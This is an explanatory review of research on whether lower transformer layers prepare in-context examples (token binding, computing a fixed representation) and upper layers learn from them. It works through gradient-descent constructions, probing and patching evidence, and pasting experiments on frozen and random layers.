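# Do lower transformer layers prepare data for upper layers that learn from it? The evidence and how general it is

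## Learning from examples in a prompt, and what a split between layers would mean

A transformer is the type of neural network that underlies most current language models. Training sets its weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, and they normally stay fixed afterward. A trained transformer can still perform a new task, with its weights unchanged, if its prompt contains a few examples of that task. Researchers call this in-context learning. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) give the example of a prompt that pairs "maison" with "house" and "chat" with "cat" and then stops after "chien". A language model continues with "dog".

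When a transformer learns from examples in a prompt, its weights do not change, so something else in the network has to do the work that weight changes do in ordinary training. One proposal is that the work is split between the layers. The lower layers would form a preparation stage, which turns the examples into the form that later steps need. The upper layers would form a learning stage, which combines the prepared examples into a prediction rule and applies it. Whether trained transformers have such a split, and how clean it is, depends on what their layers can do.

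### What the layers do

A transformer processes its input as a sequence of tokens. In a language model these are words or pieces of words, and in the synthetic problems below they are short vectors of numbers. For each token the network keeps a running vector, the residual stream. Every layer has two components, attention and an MLP (a multilayer perceptron, which is a small network of its own), and each of them takes the residual stream as input and adds its output back. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying the internals of neural networks, write one layer as follows, leaving normalisation aside:

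h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_new = h′ + MLP(h′)

The residual stream at any depth therefore equals the original input plus everything the layers so far have added. What a lower layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it, so the architecture doesn't require preparation to finish before learning starts.

Attention moves information between tokens. It computes three vectors from each token's residual stream, called the query, the key and the value. To update a token, it multiplies that token's query with the key of every token in view, converts the results into positive weights that sum to one (softmax), and adds up the tokens' values, each multiplied by its weight. In language models, a mask limits the view to the token itself and the ones before it. The MLP transforms each token separately, in the same way at every position, so it can combine the contents of two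 tokens only after attention has brought them together.

### Regression inside a prompt

Translation is an awkward test case, because a language model may simply recognise a task that it met many times in training. Garg and colleagues instead trained small transformers from scratch on prompts of the form x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2, …, x_k, y_k, x_q. The labels y_i come from a function that changes with every prompt. In the linear version y_i = w·x_i, with a freshly drawn weight vector w each time. The pairs are the context examples, and the last input is the query, whose label the model must predict. (This query has nothing to do with the query vectors inside attention. The field uses the same word for both.)

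A transformer that memorised any single function would fail on the next prompt, but it can learn a method for getting from examples to a prediction. Training changes the transformer's own weights slowly, over millions of prompts. The weights in the vector w belong to one prompt, and if the network represents them at all, it does so in its activations, the temporary numbers computed during a single pass.

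Garg and colleagues (2022) and Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (*What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, 2022) found that transformers trained in this way predict linear functions about as well as least squares, the standard method of fitting them. Accurate predictions alone don't show whether there is a split between layers, because a split is a claim about how the network arrives at its predictions.

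### One attention layer as one step of gradient descent

Transformers may learn from examples in a prompt by gradient descent, which moves a model's weights in the direction that reduces its error. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) showed that a single attention layer can perform one step of this procedure.

Take inputs and labels that are single numbers, and a model that predicts wx. Its loss on n examples is

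L(w) = (1/2n) Σ (w·x_i − y_i)²

and the slope of this loss is (1/n) Σ (w·x_i − y_i)·x_i. A step of gradient descent subtracts the slope, times a step size η, from w.

Suppose the context examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), which fit the rule "double the input", and the weight w starts at 0. The slope is ½ × [(0 − 2)·1 + (0 − 4)·2] = −5. With a step size of 0.4, the new weight is 0 + 0.4 × 5 = 2, so the model predicts 6 for the query 3.

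Attention can produce the same number. Starting from w = 0, the weight after one step is (η/n) Σ x_i·y_i, so the prediction for a query x_q is

(η/n) Σ y_i·(x_i·x_q)

which has the form of an attention sum: a value, times the product of a key and a query, added up over tokens. Suppose that each context example occupies one token holding both x_i and y_i, and that the last token holds x_q and a zero. Choose the attention matrices so that the key is x_i, the query is x_q and the value is y_i, and leave out softmax, so that the raw products serve as weights (this variant is called linear attention). The token (1, 2) then contributes 2 × (1 × 3) = 6 and the token (2, 4) contributes 4 × (2 × 3) = 24. The sum is 30, and multiplying by η/n = 0.2 gives 6. The weight 2 appears nowhere in this calculation. The layer goes directly from the examples to the prediction.

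The full construction of von Oswald and colleagues also updates the context examples, subtracting from each label the part that the step has already explained. In the example, the labels 2 and 4 both drop to 0, leaving nothing for a second layer to fit, because 0.4 is the ideal step size for these two inputs. When the step size is not ideal, some error remains and further layers can continue the descent. For the examples (1, 2) and (3, 6), which follow the same rule, the same layer would overshoot to a weight of 4 and predict 12. The step size is part of the transformer's fixed weights, so training can only tune it to work well on average across prompts.

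To test whether trained layers actually do this, von Oswald and colleagues trained single linear attention layers on ten-dimensional problems and compared them with the construction. The predictions agreed closely on 10,000 new problems, and the trained weights matched the constructed ones after a correction for scale. Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, then proved that when the problems' inputs and weights are drawn from standard normal distributions, the single linear attention layer with the lowest possible training loss performs exactly this gradient descent step.

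The match with gradient descent is weaker in models closer to real ones. When von Oswald and colleagues restored softmax, a layer with one attention head (one set of query, key and value matrices) was less accurate than gradient descent. A layer with two heads came closer by cancelling most of the distortion from softmax.

Gradient descent is also only one candidate for the learning step. Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer*, built a two-layer network that computes the least squares line directly. The first layer subtracts the averages of the inputs and labels, and the second computes the slope from what remains, using normalisation to carry out the division. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2023), in their survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning*, describe a dispute about language models trained on ordinary text. Some researchers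 reported close parallels between in-context learning and gradient descent, while others found only a weak correlation, or found that the two respond differently to the order of the examples. A split between layers requires only that upper layers run some learning procedure, not necessarily gradient descent, on data that lower layers have prepared, and Hagiwara's network does this.

### Why inputs and labels must first share a token

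The gradient step uses the product x_i·y_i for every example. Attention can compute this product only if the key and the value come from the same token, which is why the construction above put each pair into one token. Ordinary prompts put the two parts of a pair in separate tokens, such as a word and its translation, or x_i and y_i in the usual regression prompt.

A single linear attention layer fails when x_i and y_i are in separate tokens. The token with x_i can provide the right key but has no label to provide as a value, and the token with y_i has the label but not the input. Swapping the labels in the worked example shows the problem. The examples become (1, 4) and (2, 2), and the gradient step now gives a weight of 1.6 and a prediction of 4.8. But a layer that adds up contributions from the separate tokens 1, 2, 2 and 4 would return the same answer before and after the swap. Adding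 position information to each token does not help, because each term in the sum still depends on only one context token.

An earlier layer therefore has to bring the two halves together, an operation called token binding. Attention is well suited to this. Von Oswald and colleagues give weights for a layer in which each input token attends to the next position and copies its label. Akyürek and colleagues' construction for a gradient step also begins by copying, but in the opposite direction, moving x_i into the token that holds y_i.

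Von Oswald and colleagues also looked for binding in a trained network. They gave a two-layer attention-only transformer prompts with inputs and labels in separate tokens. Despite having two layers, it eventually matched the loss of only one gradient step, and it took about ten times as long to train as a network that received inputs and labels already paired. Shortly before the loss fell to that level, the first layer's output at a token became highly sensitive to the neighbouring token but stayed insensitive to the others. This suggests that the first layer binds inputs to labels and the second learns from the pairs. They call these findings preliminary, and the evidence is only a matching loss and a measured sensitivity.

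This is the simplest reason to expect a preparation stage, though it is weaker for deep networks than for shallow ones. A two-layer network has to bind in the first layer and learn in the second, but a twelve-layer network could bind in one layer and mix further preparation with learning in the rest. Tasks where the label depends nonlinearly on the input give another reason to expect preparation, since earlier layers can transform the inputs until a linear rule suffices.

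### Three claims of increasing strength

The statement that lower layers prepare and upper layers learn can mean several things, which call for different evidence.

The weakest claim of a split between layers is that the prepared data can be read from the activations at an earlier layer than the prediction can. Akyürek and colleagues reported a similar order in transformers trained on four-dimensional regression, where the sum Σ x_i·y_i (10 in the worked example) became readable around layer 7 and the fitted weight vector around layer 12. In control transformers trained with one fixed weight vector, which need no in-context learning, the sum was much harder to recover. Finding the sum before the weight vector is consistent with a split, but the same order would appear in a network without one, since any calculation reaches its intermediate results before its final result.

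A stronger claim is that the upper layers can learn without the lower ones. If they contain a complete learning procedure, they should still work when another source supplies suitably prepared data. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Transformers Learn In-Context Beyond Simple Functions?*, tested this by pasting, in which they froze the trained upper layers and trained only a small new input part for them. They consider the result stronger evidence than readings of activations, but say a more convincing account may need causal interventions. Pasting shows what the upper layers can do, but in the intact network the lower layers may still do part of the learning before the upper layers begin.

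The strongest claim is that each stage can be changed or damaged without disturbing the other. Part of this is guaranteed, because information flows only upward within a single pass, so damage to an upper layer cannot alter what the layers below it have already written. The harder requirement is that the learning stage must keep applying the same procedure when the prepared data change. Suppose someone replaces the bound token (2, 4) in the worked example with (2, 6), after preparation and before learning. If the upper layer performs a gradient step on whatever pairs it receives, the prediction must move from 6 to 8.4. Any other number would mean that the learning stage relied on something besides the prepared pairs, or followed a different rule.

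### Probes, ablation and patching

Researchers usually test the claim about order with a linear probe, a linear regression that predicts some quantity, such as the label paired with an input token, from a layer's activations. If the probe predicts that quantity well on new prompts, the layer contains it in a simple form. Researchers sometimes use more flexible probes, and Akyürek and colleagues got better predictions from a small neural network than from a linear probe. But a flexible probe may compute the quantity itself instead of finding it in the layer.

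Ablation means removing a component's output, or replacing it with an average, and measuring what gets worse. A drop in accuracy shows that the rest of the network depended on the component. Almost any ablation does some harm, so Barez and colleagues recommend comparing the drop with the effect of ablating random components of the same size, and checking that unrelated abilities remain intact.

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another and measures the effect on the output. If the output shifts towards that of the first run, the network uses the information in the activation. Replacing (2, 4) with (2, 6), as described above, is a patch of this kind, combined with a prediction of its effect.

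Ablation and patching are necessary because a network may not use the information that a probe can decode from it. In one test setting in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe on the final layer recovered the right answer in 74% of the trials where the language model had picked the wrong answer from its prompt. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) took a probe that separates true from false statements in a version of Google's Gemma 2 model and split it into smaller features. Ablating features that mattered to both the probe and the model's behaviour flipped up to 27% of the model's outputs. Ablating the same number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, compared with 1% for random features.

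Probes can also miss information that the model uses. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a transformer that counts objects in images. In its final layers, probes recovered the count from the tokens covering the objects with over 90% accuracy, yet patching those tokens left the answer unchanged. In the middle layers, probes did poorly on the same kind of token, but patching one of them could flip the answer from one object to two. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a layer has prepared nothing.

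## Regression on a fixed hidden representation: the experiment that found the split

Plain linear regression leaves a preparation stage little to do besides token binding. Guo and colleagues wanted a task that calls for more preparation, so they placed a nonlinear function between the inputs and the labels. In their prompts, the labels follow

y_i = ⟨w, Φ(x_i)⟩ + noise

where the angle brackets mean multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. Φ is the representation function, in this case a small MLP with random weights. It is the same in every prompt, in training and in testing, while w changes with each prompt as before. Once a network has replaced every x_i with Φ(x_i), only ordinary linear regression remains.

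A one-dimensional example shows what goes wrong without the replacement. Take Φ(x) = x² and the context examples (1, 3) and (−2, 12). Squaring the inputs gives (1, 3) and (4, 12), and least squares finds

w = (1·3 + 4·12) / (1² + 4²) = 51/17 = 3

For the query x = 3 the prediction is 3 × 9 = 27, which is correct. Regression on the raw inputs gives

w = (1·3 − 2·12) / (1² + 2²) = −21/5 = −4.2

and predicts −12.6. More examples would not help, because no multiple of x follows a parabola.

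When the labels contain noise, ridge regression on Φ(x) does better on average than least squares because it pulls the fitted weights towards zero. In one dimension, it adds σ²/τ² to the denominator of the least-squares formula, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and τ that of the weights. If both are 1, the example gives w = 51/18 ≈ 2.83 and a prediction of 25.5. Guo and colleagues drew the noise and the weights from normal distributions, which makes ridge regression on Φ(x) the Bayes-optimal predictor, meaning that no other method has a lower expected squared error given the same examples. This let them compare their networks with the best possible result.

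### Φ in the weights, w in the prompt

Φ never changes, so training can build it into the network's weights, which researchers call in-weights learning. The vector w is new for each prompt, so the network must infer it from the context examples. The network could not realistically infer Φ from the prompt as well, because an MLP with two layers of width 20 has 800 weights, and the longest prompts in this experiment contain 40 labelled examples before the last query.

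Shi, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers as Cross-Task Learners*, measured how many fewer examples a network needs when it stores what its tasks have in common. They used quadratic polynomials in five variables, which have 21 coefficients. They trained one transformer on the whole family and another on a small part of it, in which every function is a combination of the same two polynomials. They did not give the second transformer these two polynomials. On new prompts from the small family, with four examples each, its mean squared error was 0.078. The error was 0.667 for the transformer trained on the whole family and 0.677 for ridge regression on all 21 coefficients. The shortest tested prompts on which ridge regression got below 0.078 had 20 examples. The comparison does not show which layers store the polynomials.

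In some other tasks, in-weights and in-context learning compete. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) analyses a two-layer, attention-only transformer that has to predict the second token of a pair. The network can look the pair up earlier in the sequence or use a partner memorised in training. The circuits for these two methods compete during training, and only the lookup works for the rare part of the data. Guo and colleagues' task instead requires the network to use Φ to work out w from the examples, then use both to make a prediction. This makes the task a favourable place to look for a split, because the best method already consists of a fixed transformation followed by a simple learning step.

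### A hand-built transformer with two stages

Guo and colleagues first proved that a transformer can carry out this method (Theorem 1). Their proof specifies the weights of a suitable network for any Φ that is an MLP with L layers. Inputs and labels sit in separate tokens, as usual. Each token also contains numbers that encode its position and whether it holds an input or a label.

The first L + 1 layers compute Φ(x_i) at every input token. Each layer of Φ multiplies its input by a matrix B and then applies a leaky ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and multiplies negative ones by a small factor ρ. The transformer's MLPs use the plain ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, but they can produce the leaky version as ReLU(Bx) − ρ·ReLU(−Bx). In the attention step that follows, each input token attends only to itself, which replaces its old vector with the new one.

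The next layer copies Φ(x_i) into the label token that follows. When token k attends to token ℓ, the score is k·(1 − (k − ℓ − 1)²). For token 4, this gives 4 for token 3, 0 for tokens 2 and 4, and −12 for token 1. The construction replaces softmax with a ReLU divided by k, so token 3 gets a weight of 1 and the others get 0. After L + 2 layers, every label token holds a complete pair (Φ(x_i), y_i). In the worked example, the pairs would be (1, 3) and (4, 12), and the query token would hold 9.

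The remaining layers approximate ridge regression by gradient descent. Each input token has its own weight vector, which starts at zero. At every layer, two attention heads compute the gradient of the squared error over the pairs before that token, a third head adds the gradient of the penalty, and the weight vector is updated by one step. A final layer multiplies the finished weight vector by Φ(x_i) to produce the prediction. The residual stream therefore contains the fitted weights explicitly, unlike in the one-layer construction of von Oswald and colleagues. Because each input token has its own regression, the network predicts every label in the prompt from the pairs before that label, in a single pass.

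The number of gradient steps is about

3κ·log(B/ε)

where ε is the largest acceptable distance from the true ridge prediction and B depends on the sizes of Φ(x) and w. The factor κ equals 1 plus the squared maximum length of Φ(x), divided by the strength λ of the ridge penalty. Extra accuracy is fairly cheap under this formula, because making ε ten times smaller always adds the same number of layers, about 7κ. A weak penalty is expensive, because it makes κ large.

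The theorem shows that such a transformer exists, but not that training finds it. Training seems to find something else, at least in the upper layers. In the experiments, Φ(x) has length 1 and the noise σ is usually 0.1. Guo and colleagues set λ = σ²/τ², which is then 0.01, so κ is 101. By this bound, coming within 0.1 of the ridge prediction would take more than a thousand steps, but the trained networks have only twelve layers. The bound is for the worst case, and gradient descent would converge sooner on typical prompts. Still, if a trained network works in two stages, its learning stage must use far fewer layers than the one in the proof.

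The paper also derives how many training prompts are enough to find a network nearly as accurate as the constructed one. This guarantee covers only accuracy.

The theory leaves open which components of a trained network would do the preparing. The construction computes Φ in the MLPs, and *On the Role of Transformer Feed-Forward Layers in Nonlinear In-Context Learning* (2025) proves that a transformer with linear attention and no MLPs, however deep, cannot beat the best linear model on a nonlinear target. But Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Learning for Nonlinear Regression with Transformers*, constructed networks in which attention itself computes nonlinear features for a regression to use, such as polynomials and splines (curves made of polynomial pieces).

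### How well the trained networks predict

Guo and colleagues trained a separate network for each version of the task. Each network resembles OpenAI's early language model GPT-2 but is smaller. It has 12 layers, 8 attention heads per layer and a residual stream of 256 numbers per token. The inputs have 20 entries (d = 20), and each prompt contains 41 pairs. Because the network predicts every label from the pairs before it, each prompt tests learning from every number of examples from 0 to 40. Training ran for 300,000 steps with 64 new prompts per step, or about 19 million prompts in all.

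The versions differ in the depth of Φ (one to four layers), the dimension of its output (5, 20 or 80) and the noise level (0, 0.1 or 0.5). Across these settings, the networks' errors were close to Bayes-optimal.

The lowest achievable error depended more on the noise and the output dimension than on the depth of Φ. This fits a network that stores Φ in its weights and infers w from the prompt. A deeper Φ is harder to compute, but the network only has to learn it once, in training. A larger output dimension adds entries to w that the network has to estimate from the examples in every prompt. With 80 dimensions and at most 40 examples, even the ideal predictor cannot determine w.

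The networks could hardly be so accurate without storing some information about Φ, but they might use it without ever writing Φ(x_i) into a token. Ridge regression needs only the products of Φ at pairs of inputs. For example, when Φ(x) = x², the product Φ(x_i)·Φ(x_q) equals (x_i·x_q)², so a network could multiply the raw inputs and square the result, with no separate preparation stage. Guo and colleagues therefore had to look at the activations to find out whether the networks prepare the data first.

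### Where the representation can be read

They fitted linear probes to the output of every layer, using 2,304 prompts for fitting and 256 others for testing. They trained one set of probes to recover Φ(x_i) from the input tokens, another to recover it from the label tokens, and a third to recover the Bayes-optimal ridge prediction from the input tokens. As a control, they also fitted probes to the raw inputs. The control matters because part of Φ(x) is a linear function of x, which a probe could recover without any computation by the network.

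At the input tokens, the error for Φ falls through the lower layers and rises through the upper ones. The layer where Φ is easiest to read ranges from 1 to 5 in the main experiments, and it comes later when Φ is deeper. At the label tokens, Φ appears only around layers 5 and 6. The error for the ridge prediction falls steadily from layer to layer.

The clearest case is a network trained on a four-layer Φ with noise of 0.1. Φ can be read from the input tokens by layer 5 and from the label tokens by layer 6, and the ridge prediction starts to improve step by step from layer 7. This is the same order as in the theorem, where the network computes Φ, copies it, and then learns from it.

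Other results fit the theorem less well. In the construction, Φ(x_i) stays in the input token until the last layer, which multiplies it with the fitted weights. In the trained networks, it becomes harder to read long before that. The upper layers may be overwriting it as it becomes less useful, or storing it in a form that a linear probe cannot recover. Guo and colleagues also found that the upper layers lose more of Φ at the first four tokens than at later ones, although the lower layers compute it in much the same way at every token. They do not explain the difference.

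The copying is also imperfect, since probes recover Φ less accurately from the label tokens than from the input tokens. Some of Φ is either lost or copied in a nonlinear form, because a linear probe could undo a simple change of coordinates. The predictions are still almost optimal, perhaps because the learning stage doesn't need a perfect copy, or because it receives the rest of Φ by a route that these probes don't cover, such as directly from the input tokens.

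The steady fall in the error of the ridge prediction is limited evidence for a split, because we would also expect it from a network that mixes preparation and learning. If learning began only after preparation had finished, the error should stay roughly level at first and then drop. Guo and colleagues report a strong separation only in certain runs, such as the one with the four-layer Φ. They support their reading with the pasting experiment, in which the upper layers solved linear regression problems almost on their own. They also found similar copying in networks trained to predict the next state of a dynamical system.

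Guo and colleagues added harder representation functions in the version of their paper published at a 2024 conference. When Φ was an MLP with 8, 12 or 16 layers, the networks still matched the best ridge regression. They seemed to stop computing Φ at layer 7 and begin the regression at layer 8. A 16-layer Φ has more layers than the whole transformer, so the network must compute Φ, or a good approximation to it, by a shorter method than the construction's, which reproduces Φ one layer at a time.

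The networks did slightly worse than the best ridge regression on very wide functions, those with 100 to 300 output dimensions. At 300 dimensions, which is more than the 256 numbers in the residual stream, they needed an extra layer to compute Φ.

The new tests also included functions that act on each entry of x separately, such as the square from the worked example. For these simple functions, Φ was readable within the first two layers, and copying happened between layers 4 and 6. The probes do not show what the layers between these two stages do. They do show that the prediction improves from layer to layer after the copying. Guo and colleagues write that this last stage is gradient descent, but other iterative methods would also produce the improvement.

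The experiment gives good support to the weakest of the three claims about a split, that the prepared data become readable before the prediction does. It also shows that the boundary moves with the task, since the same twelve-layer architecture finishes computing Φ at layer 2 when Φ is simple and at layer 7 when it is deep. The general idea is still unsettled. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) calls it "one hypothesis" that later layers adapt their computations using information retrieved in earlier ones, and adds that it is not known how the parts of a transformer interact to make this possible.

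### Choosing between several representations

In a harder version of the task, Guo and colleagues generated three or six representation functions, all three-layer MLPs. Each prompt used one of these, with no indication of which, so the network had to work out both w and the right Φ from the examples.

The ideal method fits a ridge regression for each candidate and combines the predictions, giving more weight to candidates that predicted the earlier labels well. Suppose the candidates in the worked example are x² and x. After the pair (1, 3), both give w = 3 (ignoring the ridge penalty). For the next input, −2, x² predicts 12 and x predicts −6. The label is 12, so unless the noise is very large, x² gets almost all the weight from then on.

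The trained networks approached the accuracy of this method, though not as closely as with a single Φ. A ridge regression given the right Φ in advance did better than both, and its lead was slightly larger with six candidates than with three.

Probes of the networks with three candidates suggest that the lower layers compute all three representations. The probes could read them about equally well there. At the input tokens, all three were easiest to read at layer 3, one layer earlier than in a network trained on a single Φ of the same depth, even though the network with three candidates has more to compute. From layer 4, the three ridge predictions also became easier to read.

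With noise of 0.1, the representation that the prompt used became the most readable in the upper layers, while the others became harder to read, until they were no easier to recover than they were from the raw inputs. The weights for choosing among the candidates became readable quite suddenly at layer 10, and the last layer mainly contained the right candidate's prediction. With noise of 0.5, the three representations stayed about equally readable throughout, and the last layer still contained all three predictions.

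Guo and colleagues conjecture that the networks choose between candidates in two ways, depending on the noise. When there is little noise, they select while they learn, and stop working on candidates that fit badly. When there is a lot of noise, they finish all the regressions and then select. This would make sense, because it takes longer to tell which candidate is right when the labels are noisy, so a network that dropped a candidate early would more often drop the right one. But the conjecture is based on probes at two noise levels, and Guo and colleagues say it needs more work.

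If the conjecture is right, two stages are not enough to describe these networks. The lower layers still prepare the data in a way that doesn't seem to depend on the labels. Above them, selection follows learning in the high-noise network and overlaps with it in the low-noise network.

### Improving the stored part during training

Guo and colleagues also probed one network during training. After 2,000 steps, the probes could not recover Φ from any layer. After 5,000 steps, Φ had begun to appear, and the lower and upper layers had started to differ. The pattern across layers was the same after 10,000 steps, with smaller errors. The probes improved together with the network's predictions, but this does not show that a better Φ caused the better predictions.

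Fu, Yang and colleagues (2024) provide more direct evidence in *Breaking through the Learning Plateaus of In-context Learning in Transformer*. They distinguish a weights component, which the network computes from the query using its weights alone, from a context component, which also depends on the context examples. In Guo and colleagues' task, Φ(x_q) would belong to the weights component and the estimate of w to the context component.

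Fu and colleagues used pictures of simple 3D scenes that vary in six properties, such as the colour, shape and size of an object. In each prompt, the labels encode one of these properties. The network has to recognise the properties of the query image, which is the role of the weights component, and infer from the examples which property the labels encode. In the easy version, a given colour or shape has the same label in every prompt. In the hard version, labels are reassigned at random for each prompt.

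In the hard version, training went through a long plateau before the network improved rapidly. The plateau was longer when more label assignments were possible. Probes showed that the weights component got worse during training, leaving the network with less readable information about an image's properties than it had at the start. Across versions of the task, the plateau lengthened almost linearly as the quality of the weights component, measured after 50 passes through the training data (epochs), decreased.

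Fu and colleagues suggest that the two components hold each other back. As long as the network cannot infer the relevant property from the examples, recognising all the properties of the query hardly improves its predictions, so training has little reason to preserve that ability. They tested this by strengthening the weights component in three ways:

- **Warm-up:** They trained on the easy version for a few epochs before switching to the hard one. This removed the initial plateau, although the weights component declined again after the switch.
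- **Mixed training:** They took half of the training data from each version, and no marked plateau appeared. A model with 6.69 million parameters reached about the same accuracy after 20 epochs as a model with 13.88 million parameters trained for 50 epochs on the hard version alone.
- **An extra training target:** They rewarded the network for identifying all six properties of each image, which sped up learning considerably. Rewarding it for identifying the relevant property, a test of the context component, made little difference.

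The comparison between the two rewards is the most informative result, because both give the network extra information about the task, but only the one aimed at the weights component helped much. Warm-up and mixed training are harder to interpret, because the easy version also gives the network practice in finding the relevant property.

Fu and colleagues also tried a task closer to Guo and colleagues' regression problems. Its label is the sign of w·x and there is no Φ to learn, so the weights component only has to carry x into the network intact. A six-layer transformer did this poorly when x had more than 30 dimensions, and the extra training target helped noticeably only in those cases. In-context learning can therefore stall because of poor preparation even when the inputs need no transformation.

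The results also held on two language tasks, with some differences. In one, based on sentences from a sentiment dataset, mixed training did worse than ordinary training for about the first 30 epochs and clearly better after 35. Fu and colleagues think the benefit comes later because the weights component is harder to improve for sentences than for their images. In the other, the network had to pick one of four words by position, and the extra training target shortened the plateau.

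These experiments show that in-context learning depends on the part of the computation stored in the weights, but they provide little evidence about where that part is located. Fu and colleagues describe their division as conceptual, not physical. They probed whichever layer gave the best results and applied the extra target to the network's final output before classification. Such training could also help a network that prepared data and learned from it in the same layers. Their closest link to a split between layers is a theoretical construction. If some layer already contains a perfect weights component, at most three additional layers are enough for strong in-context learning.

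## Testing the upper layers on their own

If the lower layers were removed and ordinary regression data fed into the upper ones, a failure would not show that the upper layers cannot learn on their own, because the data might just be in the wrong format. In the trained network, layer 5 received only the output of layer 4, which is 256 numbers per token in an arrangement that developed during training. Nobody knows this arrangement well enough to reproduce it by hand.

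Guo and colleagues avoided this problem with a method called pasting. They trained a new input part to translate the data into a format that the frozen upper layers can use.

### The pasting experiment

They started from a network trained on a three-layer Φ with 20 output dimensions and noise of 0.1. Because the probes suggested that this network finishes computing Φ at layer 4, they kept layers 5 to 12 and froze them. They also kept the original output matrix, which turns the last layer's activations into a prediction. The new problems were plain linear regression with the same noise level and 20-dimensional inputs, so that each x_i has the same size as the Φ(x_i) it replaces. Training then changed only the input part. Guo and colleagues tried three versions of it:

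- A linear map applies the same matrix to every token. Inputs and labels stay in separate tokens.
- A linear map with copying works in the same way, except that each label token already contains a copy of x_i next to y_i.
- A transformer block consists of one full layer, with attention and an MLP. It receives inputs and labels in separate tokens.

With the transformer block, the pasted network's error was nearly optimal. The two linear versions gave reasonable but clearly worse results, and copying helped slightly.

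Guo and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer alone on the same regression problems to check whether the block could have solved them itself, with the frozen layers only passing on the answer. Its error was about 1.01, no better than always predicting zero (the linear part of the labels has a variance of 1, and the noise adds 0.1² = 0.01). They had expected this, because a single attention layer can't form the products x_i·y_i when x_i and y_i are in separate tokens. They conclude that the upper layers do most of the learning.

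The comparison is convincing because it used the same 20-dimensional problems. In one dimension, a single layer can do much better. *Re-examining learning linear functions in context* (Naim, Fouilhé and Asher, 2024) trained small transformers on functions of the form f(x) = ax + b, also with inputs and labels in separate tokens. A one-layer model with four attention heads had a mean squared error of 0.0 after rounding, against 2.19 for always predicting zero. Two points determine a line, so the four heads could fetch two inputs and two labels, and the MLP could do the arithmetic. With 20 unknown weights, this shortcut would need 20 examples.

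The linear map treats each token separately, so it cannot bring inputs and labels together, and the frozen layers must have done the token binding. This agrees with the probes, which found Φ in the label tokens only around layers 5 and 6, above the point where Guo and colleagues cut the model. Layers 5 to 12 therefore seem to contain the end of the preparation stage as well as the learning stage. That may be why copying x_i into the label token in advance made little difference.

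The pasted problems also differ from the data on which the upper layers were trained. Φ ends by applying a leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers to a hundredth of their size, and then scaling the vector to length 1. Φ(x) therefore has hardly any clearly negative entries, while about half the entries of a normally distributed x are negative. Good results despite this difference suggest that the frozen layers can handle more than the exact distribution they were trained on. But the trained input part may have re-encoded the inputs to be more like that distribution.

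### What untrained layers can do

The one-layer baseline measures what the input part can do alone, but not what it could do in front of eight frozen layers that never learned regression. The difference matters because training adjusts the input part to use anything useful in the frozen layers, and even random layers contain much that is useful.

Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, froze the layers of two-layer transformers at their random initial values. They trained only the output matrix and the embeddings, which are the input vectors that represent tokens and positions. With a width of 1,024 numbers per token, these networks reached 100% accuracy on four tasks: addition modulo 199, addition of ten-digit numbers, checking whether parentheses balance, and looking up a value in the prompt. A fully trained LSTM, an older type of network, reached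 only 53% on the ten-digit addition.

The lookup task is the closest to in-context learning. The prompt lists markers with their values, such as a 1 b 2 c 3, and ends with one of the markers, whose value the network must return. In a random network with trained embeddings, Zhong and Andreas found a first-layer head that connects each value to its marker and a second-layer head that connects the final marker to its value. These heads perform token binding and then retrieval, even though their weights were never trained. Frozen layers that can do the same after pasting are therefore only weak evidence that the layers learned to do it.

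There is also theoretical support. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) proves that a suitable prompt can make even a fully random transformer reproduce the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, which predicts the label of a new input by averaging known labels, with more weight on those whose inputs are closer to it. This estimator is a crude substitute for ridge regression in 20 dimensions, but it is still a learning procedure.

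Zhong and Andreas explain their results by showing that the trained embeddings steer the computation into a small subspace, a few of the available directions, where the random layers already do what the task requires. Random layers work poorly when a task needs many directions. In their tests of how well random transformers could imitate other small transformers, the error rose sharply as the width of the imitated network increased from 12 to 16 to 32. On a task that requires memorising arbitrary facts, random transformers of width 128 stored 5% of the examples, compared with 80% for fully trained ones.

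Frozen random layers of width 256 may well be unable to support regression with 20 unknown weights. These results cannot settle the question, because Guo and colleagues' best input part was a whole transformer block, which can do much more than a table of embeddings.

Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2023) ran the closest version of the missing control in *Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs*. They froze the language model GPT-2 and trained small networks at its input and output to solve problems with binary inputs and labels. In one task, each prompt contained 100 points. The first 20 had random labels, and each later point took the label of its nearest neighbour among the earlier ones. Frozen GPT-2 labelled the later points almost perfectly. A frozen transformer of the same size with random weights, and with input and output networks trained in the same way, did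 little better than chance.

A pasting experiment needs to show a gap like this. Bhattamishra and colleagues also found attention heads in GPT-2 that look up the label of the nearest earlier input, and they conclude that GPT-2 must have learned this mechanism from text. In a second task, the model had to learn which input bits must all have certain values for the label to be 1. Frozen GPT-2 again did much better than the random network, but it fell well short of a transformer trained in full.

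The gap can also be small. Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021), in *Pretrained Transformers As Universal Computation Engines*, reused a frozen GPT-2 on images, bit strings, lists of arithmetic operations and protein sequences. They trained only the input and output layers, the position embeddings and the scaling parameters of the normalisation layers, which make up less than 0.1% of the weights in their main example. On handwritten digits, the frozen language model reached 98.0% accuracy. A frozen random transformer reached 91.7%, about the same as a linear classifier on the raw pixels. On a task that combines two bit strings, both scored 100%. The largest gap was on recalling a partly masked bit string, where the language model scored 100% and the random transformer 75.8%.

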